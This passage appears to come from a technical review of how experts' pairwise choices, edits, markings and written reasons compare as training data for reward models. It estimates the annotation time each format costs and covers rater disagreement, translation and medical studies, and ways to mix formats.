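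Three experts who are each consistent can together produce labels that no set of scores fits. Suppose one psychiatrist ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if the psychiatrists had no preferences.

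To test how reward models handle real disagreements, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, once on the majority label for each comparison and once on all the individual labels. Training on all the labels made the model less confident overall, although in principle it should teach the model to be unsure only where people disagree. On comparisons where raters had agreed, the average probability it gave to its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Neither version could distinguish disputed comparisons from agreed ones, scoring 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

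Their alternative gives each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The difference between two answers then has a distribution of its own:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A \sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and anything outside that range as a preference. The predicted amount of dissent depends on the standard deviation of the difference as well as its mean. If A's mean is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that 7% of raters will prefer B when the standard deviation is 1, and 31% when it is 3.

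This model identified disputed comparisons better than the others, scoring 0.615 on the same measure, and predicted which answer people preferred just as well. That score is still modest, so a hospital that sent only the flagged records to a second physician would miss many disputes. The spread also doesn't show whether the raters differ in taste or some overlooked a dose.

Recruiting more raters won't necessarily help if they apply different standards. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports an experiment with control tasks in which the number of preference pairs stayed fixed while the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100. Three kinds of reward model got worse, one of them sharply, because they had to be fitted to more conflicting criteria. A model that could assign different preferences to separate parts of its network performed about the same. Developers can only use such methods if they keep each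 rater's label with the rater's identity and qualifications. If they keep only the majority vote, they can't distinguish a physician who alone noticed a wrong dose from a careless rater.

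## What an hour of expert time yields in each format

An experiment that trains one reward model on 1,000 edits and another on 1,000 pairwise preferences favours the edits if each of them took five times as long to make. A hospital that can spare its physicians for ten hours needs to know what those ten hours would buy in each format. If an edit takes time $t_e$ and a choice takes $t_c$, the edit breaks even when it is worth

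$$k = \frac{t_e}{t_c}$$

choices. Extra data usually helps less as a dataset grows, so "worth" here means that a reward model trained on $n$ edits does as well as one trained on $kn$ choices.

### A budget of ten hours

At the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes per comparison in JudgmentBench, ten hours would yield about 312 comparisons. That estimate is optimistic, partly because each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three possible pairs, so one reading of a document served two comparisons. The median also doesn't reflect how long the slow cases took, though they count toward the ten hours. The time that Yang and colleagues recorded across both formats averages 4.8 minutes per judgement, while the midpoint between the two formats' medians is 3.3. If the two averages had the same ratio as the medians, a comparison took about 2.8 minutes on average, and ten hours would yield about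 215.

Other comparisons take much longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers based on a source document. The paper does not describe these raters as experts. In *ProMedical* (2026), licensed physicians needed about 30 minutes to compare two medical answers and check them against a detailed rubric.

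Any estimate of editing time has to include the time experts spend on drafts they leave unchanged. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the nine ophthalmologists took an average of 50 seconds when they edited a short draft answer to a patient, a rate of 717 edits in ten hours. But they edited only 34 of 144 drafts and spent more than half of their time on the rest. Including that time, each edit took about 118 seconds. Telling the model what to change was slower than editing directly, at 85 seconds per edited answer before counting time spent on the unedited ones.

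Studies have also timed experts writing reasons. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education experts labeled remarks by tutors and explained each label, and each expert took 169 minutes for 60 labels. Rubrics take longer per item. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a mean of 17.7 minutes of clinicians' time for each accepted rubric, but a rubric can be used to score any number of answers to the same case.

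| Material and raters | Format | Minutes per record | Records in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents, lawyers | Choice | 1.9 | 312 |
| Long answers, raters not described as experts | Choice | 7.0 | 86 |
| Long answers, raters not described as experts | Choice, marked passages and reasons | 7.6 | 79 |
| Medical answers, physicians | Choice with rubric checks | 30 | 20 |
| Short answers to patients, ophthalmologists | Edit, including time on unedited drafts | 2.0 | 305 |
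| Tutors' remarks, education experts | Label with a written reason | 2.8 | 213 |
| Clinical cases, clinicians | Rubric | 17.7 | 34 |

The slowest choices in the table took 16 times as long as the fastest, so the material and the instructions matter at least as much as the format. Dividing the ophthalmologists' time per edit by the lawyers' time per choice therefore doesn't give a break-even point, because that calculation requires times from the same people working on the same material.

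If a lawyer needed 5 minutes to repair a JudgmentBench document, ten hours would yield 120 edits, and each would have to be worth 2.6 comparisons to match ten hours of comparing. At 20 minutes per document, the lawyer would produce 30 edits, and each would have to be worth 10.4 comparisons.

Reasons don't have to add as much value as edits to justify the expert's time, because the expert has already read both answers. If writing a reason adds one minute to a lawyer's choice, ten hours yield 205 choices with reasons, and each must be as useful for training as 1.5 choices without reasons to make up for the extra time. In robot simulations by Hwang and colleagues, reasons written by software were far more useful than that.

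### Formats timed on the same material

In an early equal-time comparison from translation, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020, *Correct Me If You Can*) had ten students, eight of them in translation or interpreting, work on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. The students corrected some sentences and marked the wrong words in others by clicking on them. A correction took about five times as long as a marking, or 42 seconds more, which implies roughly 53 seconds for a correction and 10 for a marking. The paper's conclusion puts the saving at "several orders of magnitude", which contradicts its own measurements. An hour would yield about 69 corrections or 340 markings.

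The researchers then fine-tuned one translation system on each kind of record. Training on the markings made unmarked words more likely and marked ones less likely. The table reports TER, the amount of editing needed to turn the output into a reference translation (lower is better), and BLEU (higher is better).

| Training data | TER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| 1,035 corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 |
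| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| 1,042 markings | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Words marked at random | 58.1 | 24.1 |

With about 1,000 records each, the two formats tied on these measures. A fifth of the corrections took about as long to make as all the markings, and when annotation time was equal, the markings did better. The researchers estimated that markings became more efficient from about 5.5 hours of annotation. Random markings, in the last row, produced about 40% of the improvement in TER, so some of the gain must have come from further training on TED talks, regardless of what the students had marked.

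Part of the time spent on corrections was probably wasted. Students left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and they rewrote some translations that were already adequate. But they agreed less about markings (an alpha of 0.20, against 0.54 for corrections), and a marking cannot show that something is missing, such as an allergy omitted from a discharge record. For the apixaban dose, typing "2.5" takes hardly longer than marking the "5", and it also supplies the correct value.

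Language models can now turn people's markings into edits. In a pilot study, *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), nearly 70% of a model's edits to marked words were correct. CH-Wang and colleagues built a training method in which people likewise mark text and a model edits it. Their raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in two answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than a choice alone. That is 36 extra seconds for about ten highlighted passages and 40 ticked reasons, so marking probably replaced some of the deliberation that goes into a plain choice.

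Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the previous one. Human judges compared the resulting models' answers on new prompts. The model trained on the rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on the choices. That 169-point gap corresponds to winning 73% of direct comparisons, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

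The rewrites yielded 1,303 training pairs, compared with 277 for the choices. When the researchers cut the rewrite pairs to 277, the rating fell only to 1620. Most of the extra pairs added almost nothing, so the number of training pairs per hour is a poor measure of a format's value.

The experiment is strong evidence that marking faults can be worth a little extra time. It is weaker evidence about experts' edits, because a language model did the rewriting. The experiment also involved training a language model directly, with no separate reward model.

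### Six formats in equal numbers

Metz and colleagues trained separate reward models on six types of feedback, using 10,000 simulated records of each. The types were ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations of good behaviour, descriptions that assign a value to a kind of situation, and comparisons between two such descriptions. They then trained simulated robots and vehicles with each reward model. Several types matched or beat comparisons, and the two based on descriptions generally did best.

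Metz and colleagues also added errors to the records. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons became clearly less accurate, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise in corrections sometimes improved the behaviour the robots learned. The researchers suspect that the noise stopped the reward model from relying too heavily on almost identical pairs.

This challenges the assumption that comparisons are the best format, but it does not show which format makes the best use of an expert's time. The simulation treated a correction as taking no longer than a comparison. If a correction took a person five times as long, a fair test would set 2,000 corrections against 10,000 comparisons. The simulated corrections were also unusually good, since the software discarded any that failed to improve on the original. The descriptions came with values calculated from the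 true reward, which no physician could supply.

No published study appears to compare reward models trained on experts' edits with models trained on the same experts' preferences in medicine, law or finance, whether or not the experts spent equal time on each. Yang and colleagues suggest fitting separate reward models to their lawyers' rubric scores and preferences, then testing both on tasks not used in training. The same design could compare edits with preferences if the lawyers spent some of their time editing documents.

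### Edits that experts make anyway

So far the budget has assumed that a developer pays for every record. Physicians who correct a discharge record before signing it would do so anyway, so their edits add no labelling time. Preference labels from hired annotators typically also need a quality check, as Misra and colleagues note. Routine care can also supply a very large number of records. If a developer discarded every note with an ungrounded edit from the 30,000 encounters that Jeong and colleagues studied, their estimate implies that about 16,000 notes would remain, though some may have no edits.

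Physicians' edits to clinical notes are hard to share because the notes contain patients' medical histories, and hospitals rarely publish them. A hospital may be able to train on its own physicians' edits, but outsiders can't easily check the results or add the data to their own.

Clinicians also put uneven effort into their edits. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited AI drafts. Four changed almost nothing, 175 were moderate editors, and 28 made changes about eight times as large as the moderate group's. If all 207 wrote the same number of notes, those 28 (13.5%) would account for more than half of the everyday terms removed from the drafts. A quick review can also leave disagreements unrecorded. In the cataract study, one ophthalmologist would have told patients to wait two weeks before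 washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

Filtering also takes expert time, even if a language model does most of it, because an expert has to check the filter. At the 18 minutes per judgement that the nurse practitioners needed, ten hours is enough for 33 checks. If the filter were right in 80% of them, the 95% margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points.

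### Choices on most items, reasons or edits on a few

An expert need not use one format throughout. If a share $f$ of the choices also gets a reason or an edit that takes extra time $t_x$, a budget $T$ yields

$$n = \frac{T}{t_c + f\,t_x}$$

choices. With one-minute reasons on a quarter of the lawyers' comparisons, ten hours yield 276 choices and 69 reasons, against 312 choices and no reasons. That looks like a good exchange if real reasons behave at all like those in the simulations by Hwang and colleagues, where a quarter of the reasons kept most of the benefit. Edits are harder to fit in. If a lawyer repairs one document in ten and each repair takes 20 minutes, the budget yields 153 choices and 15 edits, and the edits use half the time.

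*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes several ways to train on a mixture of feedback formats. Developers can convert everything into one format, which is easy here because an edit and its original already form a preference pair. They can also use each format for a different purpose, such as learning the main objective from one and safety constraints from another. A hospital might use pairwise preferences to train for overall quality and dose corrections to define errors that no record may contain.

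A third approach treats every format as evidence about the same underlying reward $r$. With $D_1$ to $D_K$ for the records in each format, and assuming that the formats are independent once the reward is known,

$$p(r \mid D_1, \dots, D_K) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(D_k \mid r)$$

Each factor describes how people produce that kind of record, so developers do not have to weight the formats by hand. *MAVRL* (2026) uses this approach and reports that learning from several formats together recovered the reward better in simulated control tasks. Averaging separately trained reward models is less dependable. When Metz and colleagues averaged their six models, the result matched the best single format in one task but was no better than the average format in another.

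The few detailed records should go where they help most. He and colleagues looked for such cases by having six language models label 6,595 remarks by tutors, using written instructions with 30 possible labels. They measured disagreement on each remark as

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose label $c$. A five-to-one split scores 0.25, an even split between two labels 0.39, and six different labels 1. The experts saw only a selection of disputed cases, and a language model used their input to rewrite the instructions.

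With the original instructions, the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 53.4% of new remarks. Agreement rose to 64.9% after the experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and gave their reasons, compared with 57.8% for instructions the same experts had refined over six months. Having experts answer questions about the disputed cases instead raised agreement to 60.5%. Editing a language model's proposed instructions took less than a third as long as labelling, but the best result was only 53.7%.

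The slower format was worth its time in this case, but that doesn't show that reasons beat edits in general. The experts edited instructions rather than answers, and their edits covered 12 labels, while the labelled cases led to changes in 24. No version used labels alone, so the benefit of the reasons is unknown. The result is more useful as evidence that, in mixed collection, a few hours on disputed cases can make a large difference.

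A hospital could use several reward models and ask physicians for an edit or a reason when the models disagree about which record is better. But if all the models miss the same wrong dose, they will agree, and the record will never reach a physician. Some of the records that physicians review in detail should therefore be chosen at random.
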